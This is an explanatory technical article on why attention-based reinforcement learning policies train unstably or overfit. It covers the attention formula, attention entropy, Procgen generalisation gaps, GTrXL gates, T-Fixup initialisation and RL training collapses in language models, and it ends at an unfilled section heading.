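# Instability and overfitting in attention-based reinforcement learning policies: causes, regularisation methods and the reliability of attention as an explanation

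## What is a multi-head self-attention policy, and when is it unstable or overfitted?

A multi-head self-attention policy is a neural network that chooses an agent's actions. It uses attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, to combine parts of the agent's observations, such as image regions, sensor readings or past moments. For each part, the network computes weights that determine how much every part contributes to the next stage of computation. Researchers train these policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, on tasks such as video games, navigation and robot control.

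Training can be unstable, so that the agent learns nothing or loses what it had learned, or the agent can overfit and do well only in the environments it trained in. The attention weights look like a record of what the agent took into account, and people often read them as an explanation of its behaviour. Whether they are right to do so is a separate question from whether the agent performs well.

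### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a sequence of steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment responds with a reward $r_t$ (a single number) and a new state. The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

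$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore favours policies that reach the reward sooner.

A value function predicts the return. $V(s)$ is the expected return when the agent follows its policy from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return when it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards.

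The policy gradient is the standard direct way to improve a policy network with adjustable weights $\theta$. If $J$ is the expected return, a common form is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Moving the weights along the gradient of the log-probability makes the action just taken more likely. The bracket is positive when the return was higher than predicted and negative when it was lower. If the value function predicted 0.5 and the agent then collected 0.8, the update makes the action more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.3. Policy gradient estimates are very noisy, and subtracting the prediction reduces that noise. Methods that train a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic) are called actor-critic methods. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation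 Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit the combination with gains in stability and efficiency.

The critic has to learn too. It could wait for the end of an episode and learn from the return that the agent in fact received. Many critics do not wait, and instead move the estimate for one state towards the reward plus their own estimate for the next state $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

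Suppose $V(s)$ is 0.50, the step brings no reward, $V(s')$ is 0.80, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. The target is 0.792, the error is 0.292, and the new estimate is about 0.529. The method updates estimates partly from other learned estimates, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call bootstrapping in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*.

The update includes no check on whether 0.80 was right. If it was too high, $V(s)$ tends to end up too high as well, and the error spreads to the states that lead to $s$. An image classifier does not have this problem because its labels stay fixed during training, whereas a bootstrapped target changes whenever the network does. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*, policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, while Q-learning, which bootstraps, may diverge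 when an approximation such as a neural network replaces an exact table of values. A common precaution is to compute the target with a delayed copy of the network, so that the target changes more slowly. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a transformer as a critic.

### The attention formula, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. Attention policies use the same formula:

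$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The input is a list of tokens, each a vector of numbers. For example, a game screen might have four tokens, representing the player, a coin, an enemy and a wall. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value vector. These vectors form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ respectively. The value vectors are unrelated to the value function, which is also written $V$.

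The product $QK^\top$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, so four tokens give a 4 × 4 table of raw scores. The score in the player's row and the coin's column is large if the player's query and the coin's key point in similar directions. Training changes which pairs score high by adjusting the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, keeps them in a moderate range. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With $d = 64$, the scores would then have a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by 8 reduces it to 1. The scaled scores are called attention logits.

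Softmax then turns each row of logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The last step multiplies the weights by $V$, so each token's new vector is an average of all the value vectors, weighted by that token's row. If the player's row is 0.7 for the coin and 0.1 for each of the other three tokens, including the player itself, the player's new vector consists mostly of information about the coin.

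A single attention head averages everything into one vector, which makes it hard to keep different relations apart. Multi-head attention runs the computation several times in parallel, each head with its own three matrices, then joins the outputs end to end and multiplies them by one more learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads with vectors of length 64 instead of one head with vectors of length 512, which took about the same total computation.

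A residual connection adds the attention layer's input, $x$, to its output, which helps the training signal reach the earlier layers of a deep network. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. The original design combines the two as $\text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Attention}(x))$. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, with its own residual connection and normalisation. Attention alone does not account for the order or position of tokens, so designers also add a position signal to each one.

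After several such layers, the policy typically pools the token vectors into a single vector, from which a small network computes a score for each action. If the actions are discrete, a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. This softmax is over actions, whereas the ones inside the attention layers are over tokens.

### What the tokens are

The formula is indifferent to what its tokens stand for, and designers have made very different choices.

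*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) describes an architecture whose tokens are regions of an image. A small convolutional network (one that applies the same local filters across the whole picture) turns the screen into a grid of feature vectors, and each vector is extended with its horizontal and vertical position. The architecture treats every cell as an entity and receives no labels showing which cells contain objects. A grid of 12 by 12 cells would give 144 tokens. One or more attention layers relate every cell to every other, however far apart they are. The network then keeps the largest value of each feature across the grid and computes the action probabilities and a value estimate from the resulting vector.

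Zambaldi and colleagues tested this agent on Box-World, a puzzle in which the agent must open a chain of coloured locks with matching keys and a single wrong choice makes the level unsolvable. The attention agent solved more than 98% of levels, and agents with extra convolutional layers in place of attention solved fewer than 75%. After training on chains of at most 4 boxes, the attention agent still solved more than 88% of levels with chains of 6, 8 and 10, while the comparison agent solved 5% with chains of 6 and none with longer ones. The team designed Box-World to reward reasoning about pairs of objects, so it is close to a best case for attention. On seven mini-games from StarCraft II, a strategy video game, the attention agent outscored the same agent without attention on five, mostly by small margins, tied on one and lost on one.

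Tokens can also be time steps. An agent in a maze sees only the corridor in front of it, so a good decision may depend on something that left its view hundreds of steps ago. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the network one token per time step, so attention worked as a memory. Their 12-layer networks kept 512 past steps in each layer, which in principle let information travel across up to 6,144 steps. Attention over time steps needs a mask. Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual mask, which lets each step attend only to itself and earlier steps. The network sets the logits for later steps to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero.

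The finest division makes every number a token. Dong and colleagues feed their critic one token for each state variable (such as a joint angle), one for each action component, and an extra learned token whose final vector yields the value estimate. A robot with 20 state variables and 5 action components would need 26 tokens. Only the critic uses attention here, but the policy trains against the critic's estimates, so a failure of attention in the critic also affects the agent's behaviour.

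These choices affect how one can interpret the attention weights. A large weight on a joint angle identifies one physical quantity, whereas a large weight on an image cell in the relational architecture identifies a vector that the convolutional network has already computed from neighbouring pixels. After the first attention layer, every token also contains information from other tokens.

### Attention entropy

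Attention entropy measures how evenly a token spreads its weights. For token $i$ with weights $A_{i1}, \dots, A_{in}$, it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. Four equal weights of 0.25 give $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats, the maximum for four tokens. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17, and putting all the weight on one token gives 0. The maximum grows with the number of tokens and reaches 4.97 nats for 144 image cells, so an entropy of 1.39 would mean perfectly even attention over four tokens but rather narrow attention over 144.

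Softmax weights depend on the size of the logits as well as their order. Logits of 1, 0, 0 and 0 put a weight of 0.48 on the first token and about 0.17 on each of the others, which gives an entropy of 1.27 nats. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged but raises the first token's weight to 0.9999 and lowers the entropy to about 0.0015 nats.

The larger logits also make the attention weights harder to change. The slope of a softmax weight $w$ with respect to its own logit is $w(1-w)$, which is about 0.25 in the first case and 0.00014 in the second. A training signal that should shift attention elsewhere is therefore reduced to less than a thousandth of its former strength. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this effect when they introduced the division by $\sqrt{d}$, but the division corrects only for the number of dimensions in the vectors. The learned matrices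 can still grow during training and push the logits up again.

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked attention entropy in transformers for images, speech and text. They found that very low values went together with oscillating or diverging training, a pattern now known as attention collapse or entropy collapse. They averaged the entropy over tokens, heads and examples, which can hide a local failure. If seven of eight heads spread their weight evenly over four tokens and one has collapsed completely, the mean is still 1.21 out of a maximum of 1.39. Low entropy is also not always a fault, since a weight of 0.97 on the coin may be right when only the coin matters.

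Policy entropy uses the same formula but measures the spread of the probabilities over actions, and so how random the agent's behaviour is. Murphy's overview gives the example of a policy that applies softmax to its estimates of each action's reward. Estimates of 4.90 and 5.10 for two actions give nearly equal probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and an entropy of 0.69 nats. Estimates of 1 and 9 make the choice almost certain, so the entropy is close to zero.

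Attention entropy and policy entropy can vary independently. An agent may attend only to the enemy (attention entropy near 0) and still give dodging left and right nearly equal probability (policy entropy near its maximum). Another may spread its attention evenly over the screen and pick the same action every time. Many algorithms add a bonus for policy entropy to keep the agent exploring, but this does not by itself prevent attention collapse.

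### Instability

Researchers recognise instability by four symptoms. The loss, which training tries to reduce, may diverge, meaning it grows without limit. The return may rise for millions of steps and then drop suddenly. Runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the random events in training, may produce very different results. The agent may also never learn, and finish no better than a random policy. This last symptom is the most ambiguous because the task may simply be too hard. It suggests instability mainly when another network can learn the same task with the same algorithm, as has happened where transformers failed to learn from rewards.

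One symptom can appear without the others. Parisotto and colleagues trained agents on 30 three-dimensional tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a human gets 100. The standard transformer scored only 5, but its loss did not diverge in any of the 25 runs of a separate maze test. A variant that places layer normalisation differently scored 107 on the 30 tasks and diverged in 16% of the maze runs. Judged by divergence alone, the standard transformer would therefore seem better, even though it learned almost nothing on the 30 tasks.

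Occasional failures are also easy to miss. If 16% of runs diverge, about 59% of three-seed experiments and 17% of ten-seed experiments will have no diverging runs. Many papers in this field use three to five seeds, so their reports of stable training are fairly weak evidence unless the difference from the baseline is large.

### Overfitting and the Procgen protocol

An overfitted policy has learned things that hold only in its training environments. The usual measure is the generalisation gap:

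$$\text{gap} = \text{mean return in training environments} - \text{mean return in unseen environments}$$

Measuring overfitting requires many environments of the same kind. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen for this purpose, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates each level at random. The layout, artwork and enemy placement vary from level to level, while the rules of each game stay the same. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and has 15 actions.

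Under the protocol, the agent trains on a fixed, limited set of levels and is then tested, without further training, on levels from the full range that the program can generate. The hard setting uses 500 training levels and 200 million steps. The easy setting uses 200 levels and 25 million steps, and needs about an eighth of the computing power. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) use the 200-level version for attention policies that follow the relational architecture, and test on 100 unseen levels with ten seeds. They call the problem zero-shot policy transfer, where "zero-shot" means without practice on the new levels.

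Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting in most of the games, and agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Their networks were convolutional and had no attention, so overfitting is a general problem in reinforcement learning that attention policies share.

The gap between training and test scores can be small because the agent plays badly on both sets of levels, as Cobbe and colleagues saw in some of their games, so reports of the gap need to include both scores. The gap also measures only the drop in performance on new levels from the same generator, so an agent with no gap on Procgen may still fail if the rules of the game change.

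### One fault without the other

Suppose two agents train on 200 levels of a game with a maximum score of 10, with five seeds each. All five runs of the first agent improve smoothly and end at 9 on the training levels, but they score 5 on unseen levels. This agent is stable but overfitted, with a gap of 4. Three runs of the second agent reach 8 on both training and unseen levels, while the other two collapse halfway through training and end at 0 on both. This agent is unstable, but its gap is zero.

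The two agents need different remedies, but test scores alone would not show this, because the first averages 5.0 on unseen levels and the second 4.8. More training levels would probably help the first agent and do little for the second, whose successful runs already generalise.

Cobbe and colleagues demonstrated the first kind of failure by training agents on levels in a fixed order. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels and, judged only by their training scores, were improving steadily. When the experimenters put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

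## Why do transformers often fail to learn from rewards, and which changes to the network help?

Transformers are hard to train even when the data never change. In the original design, layer normalisation follows each residual addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that this placement gives large gradients near the output when training begins, so the first updates can do lasting damage. Adam, the usual optimiser, adds to the risk because it divides each update by a running estimate of the gradients' size. Melo (2022), in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, points out that this estimate is very unreliable at first. Researchers who train language models usually manage these problems with warm-up, starting from a tiny learning rate and raising it gradually. According to Parisotto and colleagues, warm-up and careful initialisation did not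 seem to be enough when the training signal was a reward.

### What reward-driven training adds

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so each update to its policy changes the data for the next update, whereas a classifier trains on the same photographs in every pass. Zelezetsky, Kovalev and Panov (2025) argue in *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL* that this shifting data worsens the transformer's existing instability.

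The gradients are also noisier than in supervised learning, because a return doesn't identify the right action as a label would. It measures only how well the chosen action turned out, combined with the randomness of every later step. If the agent uses a bootstrapped critic, the training targets also change as the critic learns.

Early mistakes can then spoil later data, unlike in supervised learning, where the dataset stays the same. Melo's example is a simulated two-legged "cheetah" that must learn to run at a given speed. If a few bad updates leave it lying on the ground, it keeps exploring from there, and the new data contain little about running.

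Early attempts to train transformers on rewards went badly. Parisotto and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which transformers could not solve even bandit problems, where the agent only has to find the best of a few fixed options. In *Stabilizing Transformer-Based Action Sequence Generation For Q-Learning* (2020), Stein, Filchenkov and Asadulaev trained a nearly standard transformer on four small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They took the two usual precautions for Q-learning, a replay buffer that stores past experience for reuse and a delayed copy of the network that computes the training targets. The agent still solved none of the tasks in 150,000 steps. Its returns fluctuated widely, and some runs diverged.

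The failures mostly involve transformers that attend over time and serve as the agent's memory. Attention itself is probably not the main obstacle. The agent of Zambaldi and colleagues learned from rewards with attention over the regions of a single image, and Parisotto and colleagues note that a successful StarCraft II agent had used a transformer across the units on the map.

A different learning signal can help such a transformer without any change to its architecture. Zelezetsky and colleagues first train a simpler, more stable agent with rewards, then train the transformer to copy its actions. The transformer then continues learning from rewards, using the simpler agent's already trained critic. They report more stable learning, and up to a twofold reduction in training time on image-based robot tasks. This fits the idea that training is most likely to fail early on, although the transformer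 also benefits from inheriting a competent critic.

*Memory Gym* (2023), a set of games that test memory, provides a more direct comparison. In one game, the agent must memorise ten movement commands and then carry them out. Over five runs, a transformer trained on rewards alone completed between 1.3 and 5 commands on average, because the rewards gave it too little to learn from. It completed all ten when the researchers added a second training objective, reconstructing the current image from the transformer's output.

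### Moving the normalisation and adding gates

Parisotto and colleagues made a deep transformer work as an agent's memory by changing two things inside each layer. Let $x$ be the input to a sub-layer and $F$ the sub-layer's computation, either attention or the feed-forward network. The original design and the reordered one are

$$\text{original: } \text{LayerNorm}(x + F(x)) \qquad \text{reordered: } x + \text{ReLU}(F(\text{LayerNorm}(x)))$$

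ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the original design the normalisation sits on the main path, so a 12-layer network rescales the signal 24 times. The reordered design has only additions on the main path, so if $F$ produces values near zero at the start of training, the vector for the current observation reaches the end of the network almost unchanged. The team called this design identity map reordering. Most later work uses a similar design without the extra ReLU, called pre-layer normalisation.

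The second change replaces the addition with a learned gate. Write $y = \text{ReLU}(F(\text{LayerNorm}(x)))$ for the sub-layer's output. The best gate in the team's tests was

$$\begin{aligned} r &= \sigma(W_r y + U_r x) \\ z &= \sigma(W_z y + U_z x - b) \\ \hat h &= \tanh(W_g y + U_g (r \odot x)) \\ g(x,y) &= (1-z)\odot x + z \odot \hat h \end{aligned}$$

Here the $W$ and $U$ matrices are learned, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The vector $\hat h$ is a candidate replacement for $x$, and $r$ controls how much of the old $x$ goes into it. The vector $z$ sets how far each feature moves towards its candidate. If a feature is 2 and its candidate is −0.5, the gate outputs 1.75 when $z = 0.1$ and −0.25 when $z = 0.9$. The equations come from the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes a sequence one step at a time,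 but Parisotto and colleagues apply them from layer to layer. The complete design is called the Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL) because it borrows its memory scheme from the language model Transformer-XL.

The bias $b$ determines how each gate behaves before training. The team set it to 2. If the matrix terms start close to zero, $z$ is then about 0.12 and each gate keeps 88% of its input, compared with 50% for a bias of 0. Each layer has two gates, so the difference compounds. After the eight gates of a 4-layer network, the direct path carries about 36% of the original signal with a bias of 2 and 0.4% with a bias of 0. The team compared these settings on a maze task that requires memory, with ten runs each, and the runs with a bias of 2 learned much faster.

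Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the near-identity start helps because agents must learn reactive behaviour before memory can be useful to them. An agent that cannot yet walk down a corridor gains nothing from remembering which corridor it took. In a network that begins close to the identity, the policy depends almost entirely on the current observation:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t-1}, \dots, s_1) \approx \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

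A policy using the modified network can learn simple reactions first and learn to use past observations later. In the original design, the current observation is mixed with the output of attention layers that have not yet learned what to retrieve.

The main test was DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. The baseline was an LSTM, a recurrent network that was then the usual choice for an agent's memory. All the networks below trained for 10 billion steps. The last column comes from a separate maze test, in which the team tried 25 combinations of settings and random seeds for each network.

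| Network | Parameters (millions) | DMLab-30 score (human = 100) | Share of maze runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.25 | 99.3 | 0% |
| Standard transformer | 28.6 | 5.0 | 0% |
| Reordered | 28.6 | 107.0 | 16% |
| Reordered, simpler output gate | 34.9 | 112.8 | 12% |
| Reordered, GRU-type gate, half width | 22.4 | 111.5 | not reported |
| Reordered, GRU-type gate | 66.4 | 117.6 | 0% |

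Most of the improvement came from moving the normalisation, which added no parameters. The full gated network added another 10.6 points but had more than twice as many parameters. The half-width gated network is smaller than the ungated one and still scored 4.5 points more, so size does not explain the whole gain from gating.

The two modifications seem to address different problems. The standard transformer never diverged, but it barely learned. Reordering made learning possible, but some runs then diverged. The gates appear to have removed that risk, though the evidence for this is weaker because only four of the 25 reordered runs without gates (16%) diverged. If the two designs were equally prone to diverge, all four divergences would still occur in the ungated design about 5% of the time.

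The experiments support the "reactions first" hypothesis but do not establish it. The output gate in the table leaves the main path unchanged and adjusts only what the sub-layer adds, and it did well. Another gate rescaled the main path itself, and its score fell to 51.2, with large differences between runs. Both results fit the hypothesis, but a third gate that also left the main path unchanged scored 101.0, below the network with no gate. Alternatively, a near-identity start may help simply because it makes a deep network easier to optimise. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* found that the same reordering produces well-scaled gradients outside reinforcement learning, where nothing corresponds to learning to walk before learning to remember. A task in which even the first reward depends on memory would help to separate the two explanations, because the hypothesis predicts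 a smaller benefit there.

### Changing only the initial weights

Melo kept the standard transformer and changed its starting weights instead, using a scheme called T-Fixup that other researchers had developed for supervised learning. It begins with a common random initialisation that matches the spread of each matrix's weights to its size. It then multiplies the projection matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks by

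$$0.67\,N^{-1/4}$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. The factor is 0.47 for 4 layers and 0.36 for 12, so deeper networks start with smaller weights. This limits the size of Adam's first updates, and the inventors of the scheme designed it to make both warm-up and layer normalisation unnecessary. Doing without warm-up is useful in reinforcement learning, because the learning rate also affects how the agent explores. Smaller projection weights also mean that each sub-layer adds less to the main path at first, so T-Fixup has something in common with the gate bias.

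Melo's agent had to identify which of many related tasks it faced, such as running at a particular speed, from a few steps of experience. Melo trained it with and without T-Fixup on two tasks. T-Fixup made no difference when a robot arm had to reach a target, but it was crucial for the running cheetah. Melo argues that even random movements give the arm useful information, because its reward depends on its distance from the target, while the cheetah has to run reasonably well before it can collect informative data, so a bad start can prevent it from improving. This is the most direct evidence in this literature that early failures make later data less useful, but it comes from only one task of each kind and three random seeds, and the tasks differ in other ways. With T-Fixup, training remained stable at 12 layers, although the 12-layer network needed more experience than shallower ones on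 the cheetah task.

### Ungated transformers in continuous control

More recent work has had success without gates. Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, used a block in the style of the language model GPT-2, keeping Parisotto's placement of the normalisation but not the gates. They tested it on continuous control, where actions are real numbers, such as the force to apply at each joint of a robot. Most of the experiments used two actor-critic algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Both are off-policy, meaning they learn from data collected by older versions of the policy and stored in a replay buffer. The team found that the setup around the network mattered a great deal.

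One choice was whether the actor and the critic should share a transformer, which saves memory and computation. The team compared three arrangements:

- The actor and the critic each have their own transformer.
- They share one transformer, and only the actor's gradients change it, because the training code blocks the critic's.
- They share one transformer, and both sets of gradients change it.

The first two arrangements performed about equally well, but performance collapsed when both sets of gradients reached the shared transformer. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the size of the gradients in that arrangement kept growing to extreme values, while it remained steady in the other two. The paper's list of variants swaps the names of the last two, but its graphs and advice are consistent about which one fails.

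Kachaev and colleagues attribute the collapse to a conflict between the actor's objective, which is to choose actions with higher estimated value, and the critic's, which is to reduce prediction errors. If the actor's gradient for a shared weight is +3 and the critic's is −5, they sum to −2, and the update moves the weight in the opposite direction from the one that would improve the actor's objective. This explanation is plausible, but the team measured only the size of the gradients, not whether they pointed in opposite directions. A feedback loop through the bootstrapped targets could produce the same gradient growth.

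The same team saw the problem in simple feed-forward networks with a shared layer, so it is not specific to attention. However, Parisotto's agents and those in *Memory Gym* learned even though they computed the policy and the value estimate from one shared transformer. Both used on-policy algorithms, which train only on data from the current policy or a very recent version of it. The advice to block the critic's gradients therefore applies mainly to off-policy training.

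The way the training code cut experience into sequences also caused failures. The network received the last 10 observations and chose an action from the final position. If every training sequence lies within a single episode, the first complete sequence ends at step 10. Steps 1 to 9 never appear in the final position, so the network never learns what to do there. This is a serious problem for a walking robot, which can fall over in its first second.

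One remedy is to let training sequences run across the boundary between episodes. A sequence can contain nine observations from the end of one episode and the first observation of the next, which puts the new episode's opening step in the final position. Another version replaces the irrelevant observations from the old episode with copies of the new episode's first observation. Agents trained in this way collected more reward in their opening steps. On a task in which a robot arm picks up a cube, agents trained only on sequences within an episode still did badly even after they had a full 10 steps of context. Training the network to predict an action at every position also solved the problem, but required more computation.

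On versions of the tasks that hid velocities from the agent, the best results came from combining each step's observation, the previous action and the reward into one token. Feeding observations and actions as alternating tokens worked less well, perhaps because attention then has to distinguish the kinds of input as well as their order.

With these choices, the ungated transformer matched feed-forward and LSTM agents on fully observable locomotion tasks and outperformed them when positions or velocities were hidden. GTrXL did poorly on the fully observable tasks. It was the strongest alternative on the partially observable ones, but trailed the ungated transformer on most tasks. In robot manipulation, the transformer succeeded in 65% of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place, against 59% for a feed-forward network and 22% for an LSTM. From camera images, it poked a cube successfully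 in 86% of attempts, against 61% for a convolutional network. The other manipulation results were closer, and each agent had only a few training runs.

### Are gates still needed?

Most of Kachaev's networks had one layer and a context of 10 steps, while Parisotto's had 12 layers and a context of 512 steps. A gate that helps the signal get past 24 sub-layers is of little use in a network with two. Kachaev's six-layer version, with 5 million parameters, handled the increase in size better than feed-forward networks did, but its context was still only 10 steps.

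Other comparisons also suggest that gates are not a general cure. Stein and colleagues tested many combinations of layer designs and training settings for Q-learning. Reordered layers performed best, and GRU-type gates were dropped early because networks using them diverged so often. In Parisotto's experiments, by contrast, only the gated network never diverged. Stein's screening runs lasted only 15,000 steps on small tasks, so they are weak evidence about long training, but they do show that a gate's effect depends on the algorithm around it. Parisotto's algorithm explicitly limited how far each update could move the policy, which Q-learning does not do. Stein and colleagues found that gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size, was very important for avoiding destructive updates.

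*Memory Gym* used PPO, an on-policy algorithm that limits the benefit of changing an action's probability too much in one round. Adding GTrXL's gates gave equal or lower scores and took more computation, although the researchers did not tune the gated version extensively. When they moved the normalisation back to after each sub-layer, the gradients vanished. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (2023) reports that a 40-million-parameter transformer learned stably with PPO without any of Parisotto's modifications, but needed more experience than a recurrent network of the same size at every batch size tested.

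Moving layer normalisation before each sublayer is not always enough to stabilise training. *AMAGO* (2023), a system for agents that adapt to new tasks from long histories, initially used an ungated transformer with this pre-layer normalisation, and its performance collapsed in long training runs. The team fixed this by adding normalisation and changing the activation functions, partly to prevent the attention weights from collapsing. Some recent work still uses gates. *Multi-Phase Spacecraft Trajectory Optimization via Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the gated transformer GTrXL with a memory of typically 32 to 128 steps.

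Normalising the input of each sub-layer helped across several algorithms and network sizes, so the case for it is strong. The case for gates is narrower, and a shallow network with a short context can probably do without them. For a deep network with a long memory, Parisotto's comparison is still the most relevant, and no later one repeated it at that depth and length of training. Gates are a reasonable option there, but with a different algorithm they are worth testing against an ungated version over many seeds.

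### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The largest transformers that now learn from rewards are language models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). These models avoid some of the difficulties above because they have already learned from huge amounts of text, so their early behaviour is far from random. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* found that when a language model controlled a simulated robot, keeping its pre-trained weights fixed was important for stable and fast learning.

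A widely used algorithm, GRPO, also has no critic and so no bootstrapped targets. It samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

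Training still breaks down. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns two causes, and neither is a failure of attention.

One cause is the collapse of policy entropy. The model's choice of next token becomes nearly deterministic, its answers to a problem become almost identical, and it learns little from comparing them. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how each token contributes. Suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Reinforcing the likely token then lowers entropy at a rate of 0.10 per unit of advantage, while reinforcing either unlikely token raises it at a rate of 0.40. The model picks the likely token four times as often as the other two combined, so the effects cancel exactly if success doesn't depend on which token it picks. Entropy falls when correct answers consist disproportionately of likely tokens. The model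 then samples unlikely tokens even less often, which speeds up the fall.

An earlier remedy, part of a method called DAPO, raises the limit on how much a token's probability can grow. With a typical limit of 20% per round, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so a higher limit gives rare tokens more room to grow. Luo and colleagues argue that the limit has almost no effect when training makes only one update per batch. Their method gives extra weight to the most surprising tokens in correct answers whenever entropy drops below a target. It kept models with 7 billion parameters stable for more than 5,000 steps, and its average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems was 4 to 8% higher than DAPO's.

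The other cause is that developers generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so their results differ slightly. (In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1.) The training program therefore updates a slightly different model from the one that generated the text. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why the problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model selects, and the error then spreads through all the later layers.

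*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that this mismatch can cause a collapse by itself. The researchers built a text generator, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit, and compared it with a standard generator in otherwise identical runs. With the standard generator, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a separate mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training remained stable, and the reward reached 0.753 and the test score 0.534. A smaller model without separate experts also collapsed with the standard generator, so expert selection worsens the problem but is not required for it.

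A common correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, $p/q$, where $p$ comes from the training program and $q$ from the generator. This is unbiased for each token given the text before it, but a few tokens with huge ratios can dominate a batch. In measurements by Yu and colleagues, the full correction raised an upper bound on the gradient's error to more than twenty times its uncorrected value. Several methods from 2025 therefore cap the ratio or discard tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. Yu and colleagues set the cap at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, with $\lambda$ a constant, so it is tighter for tokens that the training program considers likely, where even a modest ratio is an unusual disagreement. Their method had the best average accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. *P1-VL* (2026), a report on a model for physics-olympiad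 problems, applies a similar test to whole answers, using the product of all the token ratios. Small differences compound in this product, so a ratio of 1.001 on each of 1,000 tokens gives about 2.7.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the mismatch is just a fixed numerical fault. Its experiments link the mismatch to noisy gradients and to the way the model changes during training. A sudden increase in answer length was an early warning of collapse in these experiments, and lowering the learning rate when it occurred stabilised training and reduced the mismatch without any change to the software. The VeXact result is compatible with this account if rounding differences cause the initial error and large, noisy updates amplify it. Attention matters here only as one of the computations that the two programs carry out differently. VeXact's developers had to make the attention code add its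 numbers in a fixed order, but they did not trace the collapse to where the model attends.

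## Why do attention weights collapse onto a few inputs, and can limiting their scores prevent it?

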